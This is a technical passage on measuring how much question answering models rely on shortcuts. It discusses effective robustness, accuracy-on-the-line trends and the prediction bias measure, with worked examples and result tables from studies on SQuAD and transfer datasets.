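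In natural language inference, filtering produced a much larger disagreement between transfer tests and edited inputs. Gokhale and colleagues removed the 90% of the SNLI training data that simple classifiers found easiest. Average accuracy on ten transfer tests rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, the highest of any method, while accuracy on edited inputs fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. The transfer gain came from the three parts of HANS, which targets word overlap. Their average rose from 46.1% to 59.6%, while the average of the other seven tests hardly changed.

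For question answering, they kept only the 10% of examples on which models did worst when given the passage without the question. This lowered both scores by more than 11 points. It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from having less data and how much from which examples were kept, because they tested a random sample of the same size only for images of digits. In that test, the random sample transferred better than the filtered one.

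Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering harms adversarial robustness, but for question answering this depends on whether one compares scores on the edited questions or the drop in score that the edits cause. The edits lowered the filtered model's score by 2.2 points, from 49.6 to 47.4, and the ordinary model's by 4.2. The filtered model scored lower on edited questions because it was already much less accurate on the unedited ones.

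## Correcting for accuracy on the training dataset

Models that score higher on their training dataset usually score higher on other datasets too. A method that improves a model in general, for example by giving it more informative training targets, can therefore raise transfer scores without changing how much the model relies on a shortcut. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found gains on both the training and transfer datasets. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the transfer score rose by more than expected from the in-distribution score.

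To measure how closely the two scores move together, Miller and colleagues plotted the F1 of over 100 SQuAD models on each of their four new test sets against F1 on the original test set, and fitted a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the models' new F1 scores that the line accounts for.

| New test set | Rise in F1 per extra point on SQuAD | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 |
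| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Models that score one point higher on SQuAD tend to score about 1.4 points higher on Amazon reviews. If a method raises the two scores by exactly these amounts, the gains are not evidence that it improves robustness beyond what the higher SQuAD score predicts.

### Distance from the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a correction called effective robustness. It takes four steps:

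1. Score a set of ordinary models, all trained on the same dataset without a robustness method, on both the training dataset's held-out part and the transfer dataset.
2. Fit a line to these scores on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Use the line to predict the transfer score of the model under test from its in-distribution score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual transfer score.

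Suppose the ordinary models lie on this line:

logit(transfer) = −0.9 + 0.8 × logit(in-distribution)

For a baseline with an in-distribution F1 of 88, logit(0.88) is 1.99. The line gives 0.69 on the logit scale, which converts back to an F1 of 66.7. For a model with an in-distribution F1 of 90, the same steps give 70.2. A method that raises in-distribution F1 from 88 to 90 and transfer F1 from 66.7 to 70.2 therefore has a transfer gain of 3.5 points and an effective robustness of zero. If it had raised transfer F1 to 72.0 instead, its effective robustness would be 1.8 points.

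The logit scale accounts for points being harder to gain near the top. Going from 88 to 90 removes a sixth of the remaining errors, while going from 50 to 52 removes a twenty-fifth. On the line above, the rise from 50 to 52 predicts a transfer gain of only 1.3 points. Miller and colleagues found that using a similar scale, the probit, raised R² on the Amazon set from 0.89 to 0.94.

The correction also helps with the earlier example of two groups of questions, in which a less reliant model could score below the baseline on a transfer dataset. In-distribution, the baseline scored 79.0, the less reliant model scored 77.0, and a model with a uniform improvement of 2.5 points scored 81.5. Suppose the baseline lies exactly on the trend for each transfer dataset, and the slope is again 0.8.

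| Change to the baseline | Share of transfer questions on which the shortcut works | Transfer gain | Predicted gain | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliance | 0.80 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Less reliance | 0.75 | −1.3 | −1.7 | +0.4 |
| Less reliance | 0.50 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +4.5 |
| Uniform improvement | 0.50 | +2.5 | +2.6 | −0.1 |

At a share of 0.50, the transfer gain is the same for both changes, but effective robustness clearly differs between them. At 0.75, effective robustness has the right sign and the transfer gain has the wrong one, though 0.4 points would be hard to detect in practice. At 0.80, where the shortcut works as often as in the training dataset, the correction doesn't help, because no adjustment for the in-distribution score can recover information that the transfer dataset doesn't contain.

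### Over 350 question answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the correction to over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the training dataset. The 15 transfer datasets were Miller and colleagues' four test sets and eleven datasets in Fisch and colleagues' common format, including NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ. The reference line came from models fine-tuned in the usual way, by adding an output layer that marks the start and end of the answer and then training all the parameters on SQuAD.

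Most models lay close to one line. Fine-tuned networks of three designs were equally robust, and among BERT and GPT-2 models of different sizes, effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. The table shows where the other approaches lay.

| Approach | Position relative to the ordinary trend |
|---|---|
| RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed for robustness | On it |
| Parameter-efficient training, which changes only a small part of the network | On it |
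| Marking spans after training on a few SQuAD examples | Close to it |
| Writing the answer as text after training on a few SQuAD examples (few-shot prompt tuning) | Above it |
| In-context learning, with one or four SQuAD examples in the input and no training | Well above it |
| Zero-shot, with no examples at all | Well above it |

RXF and FreeLB both make small changes to the model's word embeddings during training. RXF adds random noise and penalises the model if its predictions change. FreeLB searches for changes that increase the model's error and trains on the altered input. Neither method targets shortcuts. A model that chooses the name nearest to a question word can make the same choice with and without these changes, so it can keep using that shortcut after training with either method.

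Awadalla and colleagues conclude that current robustness interventions don't increase robustness to a change of dataset, but they tested only these two interventions. They didn't test any method that uses a bias model, such as the product of experts, Learned-Mixin, confidence regularisation or Wu and colleagues' combination of four bias models. They also didn't test changes to the training data, such as adding adversarial or counterfactual questions. These methods might lie above the line or on it.

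Taori and colleagues had reached a similar result for image classifiers. Most robustness methods brought no effective robustness on newly collected test images. Among accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, though this did not always help. Extra data had mixed effects in question answering too. Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on SQuAD plus five other datasets. The best of these, Delphi, was well above the SQuAD models' line on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others were hardly above it.

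High effective robustness doesn't imply a high transfer score. The best model on SQuAD scored more than ten points higher there than the best in-context model, but the two had similar averages on the transfer datasets. Someone who needed answers to questions about news articles would have had little reason to prefer either. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

### Models that never trained on SQuAD

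Fine-tuned models have an advantage on SQuAD because they were trained on it. For a zero-shot model, SQuAD is just another unfamiliar dataset, so its score there doesn't include this advantage. The line therefore predicts a low transfer score, which the model can easily exceed.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse a robustness comparison. They compared image models trained on the standard dataset ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the test set was made from YFCC.

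Their solution is to predict the transfer score from both in-distribution scores at once:

logit(transfer) = b + w₁ × logit(score on dataset 1) + w₂ × logit(score on dataset 2)

Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only in-distribution test. The average was zero when the prediction also used a LAION test set. For the YFCC models, the same change reduced the average from 2.6 to 0.8 points.

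A similar reversal is possible in question answering when a method changes the training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SQuAD questions, and it scored 82.8 F1 on SQuAD and 62.8 on Natural Questions. When they trained it instead on questions written to beat BiDAF, it scored 80.0 and 66.9. If SQuAD is the in-distribution dataset and the trend passes through the first model's scores with a slope of 0.8 on the logit scale, the second model has an effective robustness of 7.6 points. But the second model's training questions resemble the BiDAF part of AdversarialQA, not SQuAD. On that part, it scored 64.3 and the SQuAD-trained model scored 53.8. If that part is the in-distribution dataset and the trend passes through the second model's scores with the same slope, the SQuAD-trained model has an effective robustness of 4.0 points. The slope is an assumption, but for a wide range of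 slopes, the choice of in-distribution dataset determines which model appears more robust.

Using two in-distribution scores requires knowing each model's training data, which researchers often don't know for large language models. Shi and colleagues also tested only image models and left language for later work. Zero-shot models' high position in Awadalla and colleagues' results is therefore weak evidence that these models use fewer shortcuts, although they can't have learned shortcuts from SQuAD training, which they didn't have.

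The few-shot results have the same ambiguity. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the SQuAD score rose and effective robustness fell. The models may have been picking up SQuAD's shortcuts, but they were also learning how much text SQuAD's annotators mark as an answer. Hazen and colleagues' experiments suggest a model can learn this from a couple of hundred examples. Learning it raises the SQuAD score, and with it the predicted transfer score, but helps little on datasets that mark answers differently.

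Awadalla and colleagues cut the passage being asked about to 200 tokens to fit the examples into the input, which probably put the in-context models at a disadvantage. The cut would have removed many more answers from long passages, such as TriviaQA's, than from SQuAD's.

### The fitted line and the models behind it

Individual models can lie far from the line even without a robustness method. In Miller and colleagues' tests, XLNet and a variant called XLNet-123 were only 0.2 F1 points apart on SQuAD but 4.0 points apart on Amazon reviews. This difference is larger than any average transfer gain from Wu and colleagues' methods. A single model's distance from the line is therefore weak evidence about a method. It is safer to train the same network with and without the method and compare the two distances. Random variation between training runs seems to be a smaller problem, at least on average.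 Awadalla and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large six times with different random seeds, and its average effective robustness hardly varied.

A straight line also doesn't fit every dataset. On DROP, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and much faster after that. A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. A method that moves a model from the middle to the upper end would appear to increase its effective robustness, even if it only moved the model along the curve that ordinary models follow.

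On SearchQA the lines were flatter, so better SQuAD models were only slightly better there. Among the zero-shot and in-context models, only the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B had an advantage on it. The shortened passages may have contributed to this for the in-context models, because SearchQA strings many search snippets together. On the new Wikipedia test set, all models scored almost the same as on SQuAD, which left little room for a robustness method to show an effect. The average over 15 datasets combines these patterns, so a method could be above the trend on average because of a few datasets.

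The logit correction can also be misleading near the top of the scale. Its formula sets the maximum score at 100, but careful people reach only about 95 F1 on SQuAD because the reference answers vary. On the illustrative line, a rise from 94 to 95 predicts a transfer gain of 2.5 points. If a model gains that point on SQuAD by imitating the annotators' habits, the gain will probably not transfer, and the model will appear less robust after the correction.

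The trend also depends on which ordinary models define it. Miller and colleagues' line covers several years of models, from BiDAF to XLNet, which differ in pretraining and size, among other things. Changing how one network is trained does not necessarily move it along the same line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images in which the test images come from a different hospital.

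They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten rounds over the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they used a training method that makes models rely on different features, because it produced a wider range of accuracies. But the pattern disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten rounds and plotted all ten networks together. These models had similar in-distribution accuracies but very different transfer accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line.

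Awadalla and colleagues trained all their fully fine-tuned span models for two rounds, so their line describes differences between models at that stage. A single model could still gain accuracy on SQuAD and lose it on other datasets as training continues.

### Methods that lower the in-distribution score

When reducing reliance on a shortcut lowers a model's score on the training dataset, effective robustness is measured against a lower predicted transfer score. If a method lowers a model's F1 on the training dataset from 88 to 85 and leaves its transfer score at 66.7, the illustrative line predicts a transfer score of 62.0, so the effective robustness is 4.7 points.

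This credit may be deserved, but a model can also lose points on SQuAD for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, if a method makes the model worse at reproducing SQuAD's usual answer boundaries, the model's SQuAD score falls, but its scores on datasets with different conventions may not. Clark and colleagues' strongest method lowered F1 on SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9. On the same line, the predicted transfer score falls by 5.5 points, so the method could lose five points on every transfer dataset and still have positive effective robustness.

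Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the same as the transfer gain. A useful method should improve both. This requirement excludes methods that lose less accuracy than expected without a transfer gain. But it also excludes the model that relies less on the shortcut in the earlier example when the shortcut works on 75% of transfer questions, because that model had positive effective robustness and a negative transfer gain.

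Teney and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing between versions of a model by in-distribution score alone. If higher transfer accuracy requires giving up some in-distribution accuracy, this practice discards the versions that transfer best before anyone tests them. In further experiments, they found an inverse relationship between the two scores, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On two of them, the training round with the best in-distribution score clearly differed from the one with the best transfer score.

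### When the trend breaks down

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends for a wide range of models, but also gave examples of changes in the data for which the trend doesn't hold. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that one cause is noisy data combined with many features irrelevant to the task, which can be enough to make the correlation negative. They proved a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear classifier. The noise is relevant to question answering because some training sets contain many faulty labels, but the result doesn't establish that the effect occurs there.

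Teney and colleagues expect the trend to depend on how much the datasets differ. Rereading the experiments of Gokhale and colleagues, they found a negative correlation on three test sets for natural language inference, where shortcuts learned in training often fail. The correlation was positive for question answering, which they attribute to a smaller difference between the datasets.

A strong positive linear trend between accuracy on the training dataset and accuracy on another dataset may mean that the test fails to expose reliance on spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derived conditions under which a change of dataset does expose this reliance, and showed that the trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined still had the trend, so models could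 do well on them while relying on spurious features.

Results on adversarial SQuAD suggest the warning has exceptions. The nearest-name rule fails on most of its passages, yet Miller and colleagues still found a positive trend. Each extra point on SQuAD went with 1.5 extra points against the most damaging sentences. The newer networks were better at reading comprehension in general, and this evidently outweighed any increase in their reliance on the shortcut. But the results were more scattered around the trend, with an R² of 0.73 compared with at least 0.89 on the four new test sets. Models with equal SQuAD scores differed more where the shortcut failed, as one would expect if some relied on it more than others.

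A positive trend can also hide groups of examples with the opposite trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a large subset of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. To guard against chance patterns, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

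In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays, a subset with a clearly negative correlation covered about three quarters of the test set. For the only text dataset, which consists of online comments labeled as toxic or not, such a subset covered about half of the test set. The correlation on the most often misclassified examples was close to zero, so these subsets weren't simply the hardest examples.

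Zero-shot models that combine images and text had positive correlations even on the selected subsets. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because those models hadn't trained on the in-distribution data either, or may have trained on all of it.

Researchers could run the same search on question answering, using per-question results from several hundred SQuAD-trained models. If they found a group of NewsQA questions on which models with higher SQuAD accuracy did worse, a likely cause would be a shortcut that works on SQuAD but fails on those questions. They would still have to read the questions to identify the shortcut.

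## Measuring reliance on a named shortcut directly

With effective robustness, we still have to infer a model's use of shortcuts from its transfer score. A more direct method is to pick one shortcut, sort the questions of a single dataset by whether the shortcut should help, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. Mikula and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure and applied it to SQuAD models trained with three robustness methods. They found that the models that relied less on a shortcut often did not score higher on other datasets.

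### Splitting the questions

The measure, which they call prediction bias, takes five steps:

1. For every question in SQuAD's validation set (10,570 held-out questions), a program computes a number that describes the shortcut. For word distance, this is the number of words between the answer and the closest word from the question.
2. A threshold splits the questions into two groups. For word distance the threshold is 7, so answers up to seven words away form one group and more distant answers form the other.
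3. The researchers draw 800 questions at random from each group, compute the model's EM on them, and repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 scores.
5. The measure is the distance between the nearer ends of the two ranges, or zero if the ranges overlap.

If E1 and E2 are the two groups' scores, and the arrows mark the lower and upper ends of their ranges, then

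reliance = max(0, E1↓ − E2↑, E2↓ − E1↑)

Here is the calculation for word distance with two invented models. The brackets give the ranges that samples of 800 questions would typically produce.

| | EM, near answers | EM, distant answers | Plain difference | Measured reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 (79.3 to 84.7) | 71 (67.9 to 74.1) | 11 | 79.3 − 74.1 = 5.2 |
| Model B | 78 (75.1 to 80.9) | 73 (69.9 to 76.1) | 5 | 0 |

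The measure is about six points below the plain difference. Model B does five points worse on distant answers, but it counts as having no reliance because its ranges overlap. Mikula and colleagues accept this because they want a cautious figure. They estimate a probability of about 95% that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

### The seven shortcuts

Five of the seven shortcuts come from earlier studies. Mikula and colleagues added the other two, the number of matching names and the position of the question's subject. The table's third column shows the result of applying each program to "Who designed the Orrin Lighthouse?" and the original lighthouse passage.

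| Shortcut | What the program computes | Lighthouse question | Threshold | Questions in the worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Words in the answer | 2 | 4 | 3,124 |
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the closest question word | 2 | 7 | 1,651 |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity of question and answer, with rare words counting more (TF-IDF) | 0 | 0.1 | 954 |
| Matching names | Names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 2 | 0 | 5,006 |
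| Shared words | Different words that occur in both question and passage | 4 | 3 | 3,281 |
| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | None, as the subject is "who" | 1 | 1,672 |
| Answer position | Number of the sentence that contains the answer | 2 | – | – |

The programs describe where the right answer is or what it looks like, but they don't check whether the shortcut would find it. In the altered lighthouse passage, which ends with "Henrik Dahl designed the Selby Lighthouse", the right answer is still Clara Voss, two words from "designed". The question therefore stays in the group with near answers, even though the nearest-name rule now gives the wrong name. A model could fail on many such passages without its measured reliance on word distance increasing.

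The formula also counts a gap in either direction. For keyword similarity, the worse group has only 954 questions. These are probably the ones with higher similarity, since most SQuAD answers share no words with the question. A model that relied on this similarity should do better on them, so the gap may reflect something else that makes them hard.

### Natural difficulty and the choice of threshold

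A gap between two groups of questions may exist only because one group is harder for any reader. To control for this, Mikula and colleagues used the answers three people gave to each SQuAD validation question. They computed the same measure for each annotator, with another annotator's answers as the reference, and took the smallest result as the human level.

For answer length, the human level is 13.6 points, slightly higher than BERT-base's 12.5. People often disagree about where a long answer begins and ends, so a model's lower score on long answers isn't evidence of a shortcut. For word distance, the human level is 0.3 points and BERT-base's is 8.6. For the other five shortcuts, the human level is at most 0.7 points. Using the smallest human result makes natural difficulty look small, but a different choice would hardly close the eight-point gap for word distance.

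Answers far from a word shared with the question could still be harder for a model that uses no shortcut. *Look to the Right* (2022) provides evidence that training matters too. In one experiment, BERT was trained only on SQuAD questions whose answer was one position away from such a word. Compared with BERT trained on all of SQuAD, its F1 was less than two points lower on test questions of the same kind and 10 to 15 points lower on the others. Both models were tested on the same questions, so the questions' difficulty can't explain the larger loss.

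Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the largest gap for BERT-base. Other thresholds might reveal a larger gap for other models, which is one reason they call their figures lower bounds. But the largest of several gaps is partly due to chance. Because they chose the thresholds using BERT-base and the same validation questions they used to measure the gap, a retrained model would tend to have a slightly smaller gap even if it relied on the shortcut just as much. This effect is probably small, because the groups are large and there are few thresholds to choose from.

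A more serious problem is that the gap can shrink because the model gets worse on the easier group. A model that answered every question wrong would have no gap. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report the score on the worse group and recommend reading the measure together with the in-distribution score.

### Pretrained networks

Before testing robustness methods, Mikula and colleagues compared several pretrained networks after ordinary training on SQuAD. The last column is the average F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

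| Network | Average reliance, seven shortcuts | Reliance on word distance | Average transfer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.0 | 8.6 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.5 | 6.6 | 53.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 3.4 | 8.0 | 52.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2.8 | 4.8 | 58.3 |
| T5-Large | 3.0 | 4.7 | 61.3 |
| People | 2.2 | 0.3 | – |

Here, the networks that transfer better mostly also rely less on shortcuts. Larger networks with more pretraining are better at reading comprehension in general, which could both improve transfer and reduce reliance on shortcuts, so this pattern doesn't mean that lower reliance caused the better transfer.

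Two models from 2022 answered without further training. Flan-T5-Large, which had seen SQuAD among more than 1,800 training tasks, had an average gap of 2.3, almost the human level. T0 had never trained on SQuAD, but its average gap of 5.1 was larger than that of any SQuAD-trained network. Its gap for word distance was low (3.2), while its gaps for keyword similarity, matching names and shared words were between 4.3 and 5.7. Training without SQuAD therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller gap on SQuAD's known shortcuts.

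### Three robustness methods against six shortcuts

Mikula and colleagues then tried to reduce BERT-base's reliance on each shortcut separately, except answer position, for which BERT-base had no measurable gap. They used Learned-Mixin and confidence regularisation, which both need a bias model, and resampling, which repeats questions from the smaller group during training until both groups are equally large.

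This gave 18 models. Each cell below contains the change in reliance on the targeted shortcut, in EM points, followed by the average change in F1 on the three transfer datasets.

| Targeted shortcut | Resampling | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | −5.6, −2.7 | −11.6, −8.0 | −1.3, +2.4 |
| Word distance | −1.9, +0.6 | +0.7, −1.3 | +1.1, +2.8 |
| Keyword similarity | −0.6, −0.4 | −2.6, −5.0 | −0.2, +2.7 |
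| Matching names | −0.9, +1.0 | −2.5, −3.6 | −0.1, +2.3 |
| Shared words | −0.8, +0.3 | +0.2, −8.2 | +0.9, +1.5 |
| Subject position | −1.0, −1.5 | +1.7, −5.8 | −0.8, +2.2 |
| Average | −1.8, −0.45 | −2.4, −5.31 | −0.1, +2.33 |

A transfer gain was not a reliable sign of lower reliance in these cells. If it were, the two numbers in a cell would have opposite signs, but they do in only 10 of the 18 cells, about as many as expected by chance. Ranking the methods by their average reduction in reliance gives the reverse of ranking them by their average transfer gain. Learned-Mixin reduced reliance most and lost most on the transfer datasets, while confidence regularisation hardly changed reliance and was the only method with an average transfer gain.

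Mikula and colleagues emphasise the case of confidence regularisation used to reduce reliance on word distance. It raised the average transfer score by 2.8 F1 points and the Natural Questions score by 7.5, but measured reliance on word distance also rose by 1.1 points. When the same method was used against shared words, it gained 1.5 F1 points, while reliance on shared words rose by 0.9.

The opposite result was more common. Six models relied less on the targeted shortcut but still lost points on the transfer datasets. A researcher with only the transfer scores would have rejected all six, though some were worth rejecting anyway because of their SQuAD scores. Learned-Mixin, when used against the keyword similarity shortcut, reduced the gap from 2.6 points to zero but also lowered EM on the worse group from 75.4 to 72.3. When used against the answer length shortcut, it raised the worse group's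 score by 1.4 points and lowered the better group's by about ten.

Resampling has the same problem on a smaller scale. It was the only method that reduced the gap for every shortcut, but for word distance the gap shrank because EM fell by about 3.4 points on near answers and by 1.5 on distant ones. Only six of the 13 models with a smaller gap scored higher than BERT-base on the worse group. Resampling against matching names was the clearest success. It reduced the gap by 0.9 points and raised the worse group's score by 0.8 and the transfer score by 1.0, while the better group's score stayed about the same.

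These results are for one version of each method. Clark and colleagues built a bias model for SQuAD from word overlap, whereas Mikula and colleagues trained a model with BERT's architecture from scratch on the group of questions that ordinary models found easier. Their model receives the whole question and passage, so it isn't restricted to using the shortcut. It was also extremely confident on the training questions in that group, and Mikula and colleagues had to scale its probabilities down. A different bias model might have made Learned-Mixin less harmful.

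### Could the datasets share the shortcuts?

Mikula and colleagues infer that question answering datasets share shortcuts, so a model can score higher on a transfer dataset while relying on those shortcuts as much as before.

To test this, they trained RoBERTa-Large on each of four datasets and used SQuAD's validation questions to measure how much each trained model relied on the shortcuts, with the same thresholds as before. Answer position is missing from the table because all its values were zero.

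| Training dataset | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching names | Shared words | Subject position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| People | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

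The model trained on TriviaQA has a larger gap than the SQuAD model for all six shortcuts. The model trained on Natural Questions relies somewhat less on word distance than the SQuAD model and much more on matching names. Štefánik and colleagues later repeated the test with the gap expressed as a percentage of the score, and again found that models trained on most of the other datasets relied on the shortcuts at least as much as the SQuAD model did.

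AdversarialQA is the exception, because training on it reduced reliance on all three shortcuts that the SQuAD model relied on more than people did. This fits how Bartolo and colleagues collected the dataset. But the AdversarialQA model was also less accurate on SQuAD. It scored 2.3 EM points lower than the SQuAD model on distant answers and about 5.4 lower on near ones, so the gap between near and distant answers narrowed without any improvement on the harder questions.

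These results make shared shortcuts plausible, but the evidence is indirect. All the scores are on SQuAD questions, and a RoBERTa model might do worse on distant answers whatever dataset it was trained on. For a transfer test, the important question is how often the shortcut works in the transfer dataset. Answering it would require splitting that dataset's questions by word distance and scoring the SQuAD-trained models on each group.

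The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, whose lexical-overlap model solved about half of the questions in both SQuAD and Natural Questions. However, they trained a separate bias model for each dataset, so their result doesn't show that a rule learned on SQuAD works on Natural Questions.

Even if the datasets share the shortcut, it can't easily explain a gain of 7.5 F1 points. On SQuAD, confidence regularisation against word distance raised EM by 0.9 points on distant answers and by about 2.0 on near ones. If each group improved by the same amount on Natural Questions as on SQuAD, the overall gain there would be between 0.9 and 2.0 points, whatever the mix of near and distant answers. F1 and EM are different scores, but the rest of the gain probably needs another explanation.

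Under the two-group formula, shared shortcuts better explain a missing gain or a loss. But Learned-Mixin's large losses can be explained without shared shortcuts, because most of its models also became worse at both groups of SQuAD questions.

### Distillation again

Of the three methods, only confidence regularisation involves distillation. In the earlier experiments by Utama and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, a large part of the gains depended on distillation.

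Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022), in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, tested distillation in question answering without protection against shortcuts. They trained a BERT-large teacher on five of six datasets, then a BERT-base student on the teacher's predictions for the same questions. They repeated this for every choice of five and averaged the results on six other datasets.

| Training | In-distribution F1 | Transfer F1 |
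|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| Best of three methods against dataset-specific patterns | – | 53.7 |
| Distillation | 76.4 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with added generated questions | 77.2 | 57.6 |

Distillation raised the transfer score by 3.1 points, more than twice the in-distribution gain, and improved results on all six transfer datasets. Sultan and colleagues conclude that small models transfer poorly mainly because they learn too little from their training data. If so, a model can transfer better because it has learned the task better, even if it still relies on the same shortcuts.

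Their teacher was about three times the size of the student. Mikula and colleagues used BERT-base for both, so the effect may have been smaller there. Research on training language models suggests that a strong teacher isn't always necessary. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports one configuration in which distillation made a model 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better at predicting other text.

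But distillation doesn't always improve transfer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) compared a self-distillation method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the language model Qwen3-8B. Both reached similar accuracy on the fields they trained on. Training on any one of four science fields with self-distillation lowered average accuracy on the other fields by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. This setting is very different from marking spans in a passage.

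The results of Mikula and colleagues contain a clue of their own. They measured how each of the 18 models had changed on all seven shortcuts, including those it was not supposed to avoid. These are some of the changes for confidence regularisation:

| Targeted shortcut | Reliance on answer length | Reliance on word distance | Reliance on matching names | F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
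| Answer length | −1.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +5.5 |
| Word distance | −1.8 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +7.5 |
| Keyword similarity | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +7.4 |
| Matching names | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Shared words | −1.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Subject position | −0.6 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +5.1 |

The six models changed in much the same way regardless of which shortcut they were trained to avoid. Only the model trained to avoid matching names clearly differed, in the column for that shortcut. The shared change probably comes from something common to the models' training. Distillation is the obvious candidate, and another is the length of training, since these models needed two to three times as many steps as ordinary ones.

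Mikula and colleagues didn't train a model distilled from the same teacher without a bias model. Such a model would help show whether the gain of about six points on Natural Questions came from distillation or from the bias models. If this model gained about as much, the bias models would have contributed almost nothing.

### Answer boundaries and unmeasured shortcuts

Most of the change in transfer scores came from Natural Questions. Averaged over its six models, confidence regularisation gained 5.9 F1 points on Natural Questions and 1.3 on TriviaQA, and lost 0.2 on AdversarialQA. Learned-Mixin lost 13.9 points on Natural Questions, 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on AdversarialQA. Scores on AdversarialQA hardly changed, although lower reliance on shortcuts should bring the largest gain there, because people wrote its questions to defeat models with SQuAD's weaknesses.

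The methods may therefore have changed how well models cope with something particular to Natural Questions, possibly its convention for how much text to mark as the answer. Answer length is the only shortcut on which all six confidence-regularised models had a smaller gap, and for BERT-base that gap was already no larger than for people. Learning from a teacher's probabilities for nearby boundaries could help a student on a dataset that marks answers differently. The TriviaQA-trained model in the earlier table is an extreme example of a learned habit about where answers start and end. It scored only 21.3 EM on SQuAD answers longer than four words, presumably because TriviaQA's answers are mostly short names.

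If boundaries were the cause, EM on Natural Questions should have risen more than F1, but the published transfer results include only F1. Another possible cause is the format of the passages, which Štefánik and colleagues suspect affects scores on Natural Questions.

The gain could also come from lower reliance on a shortcut that nobody measured. The seven programs cover only features that someone had thought of, and a bias model with access to the whole passage may have picked up others. This explanation would preserve the usual interpretation of a transfer gain, but it is hard to test. It would also have to explain why there was no gain on AdversarialQA.

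A model can use a shortcut less in its answers while its internal representations contain more information about the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a separate program could extract known biases from a network's representations. The more strongly a method pushed the model away from a bias, the easier the bias was to extract. They tested language understanding tasks other than extractive question answering. The results are consistent with lower reliance as measured by answers, but they make it less likely that these methods work by removing the feature from the network.

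### Noise between training runs

Mikula and colleagues trained each model once. Their 100 resamples account for the choice of test questions, but not for the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of newly added parameters.

Scores can vary more between random seeds on special groups of questions than on a whole test set. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each model with ten seeds. After they corrected for test set size, BERT-base's F1 varied 2.6 times as much on SQuAD passages with the most damaging added sentence as on ordinary SQuAD, and 1.6 times as much on passages with a randomly chosen added sentence.

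The cause, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that a model's answers to similar examples tend to change together. Let c_i be 1 if a model answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. Over many training runs, the variance of its accuracy on N questions is

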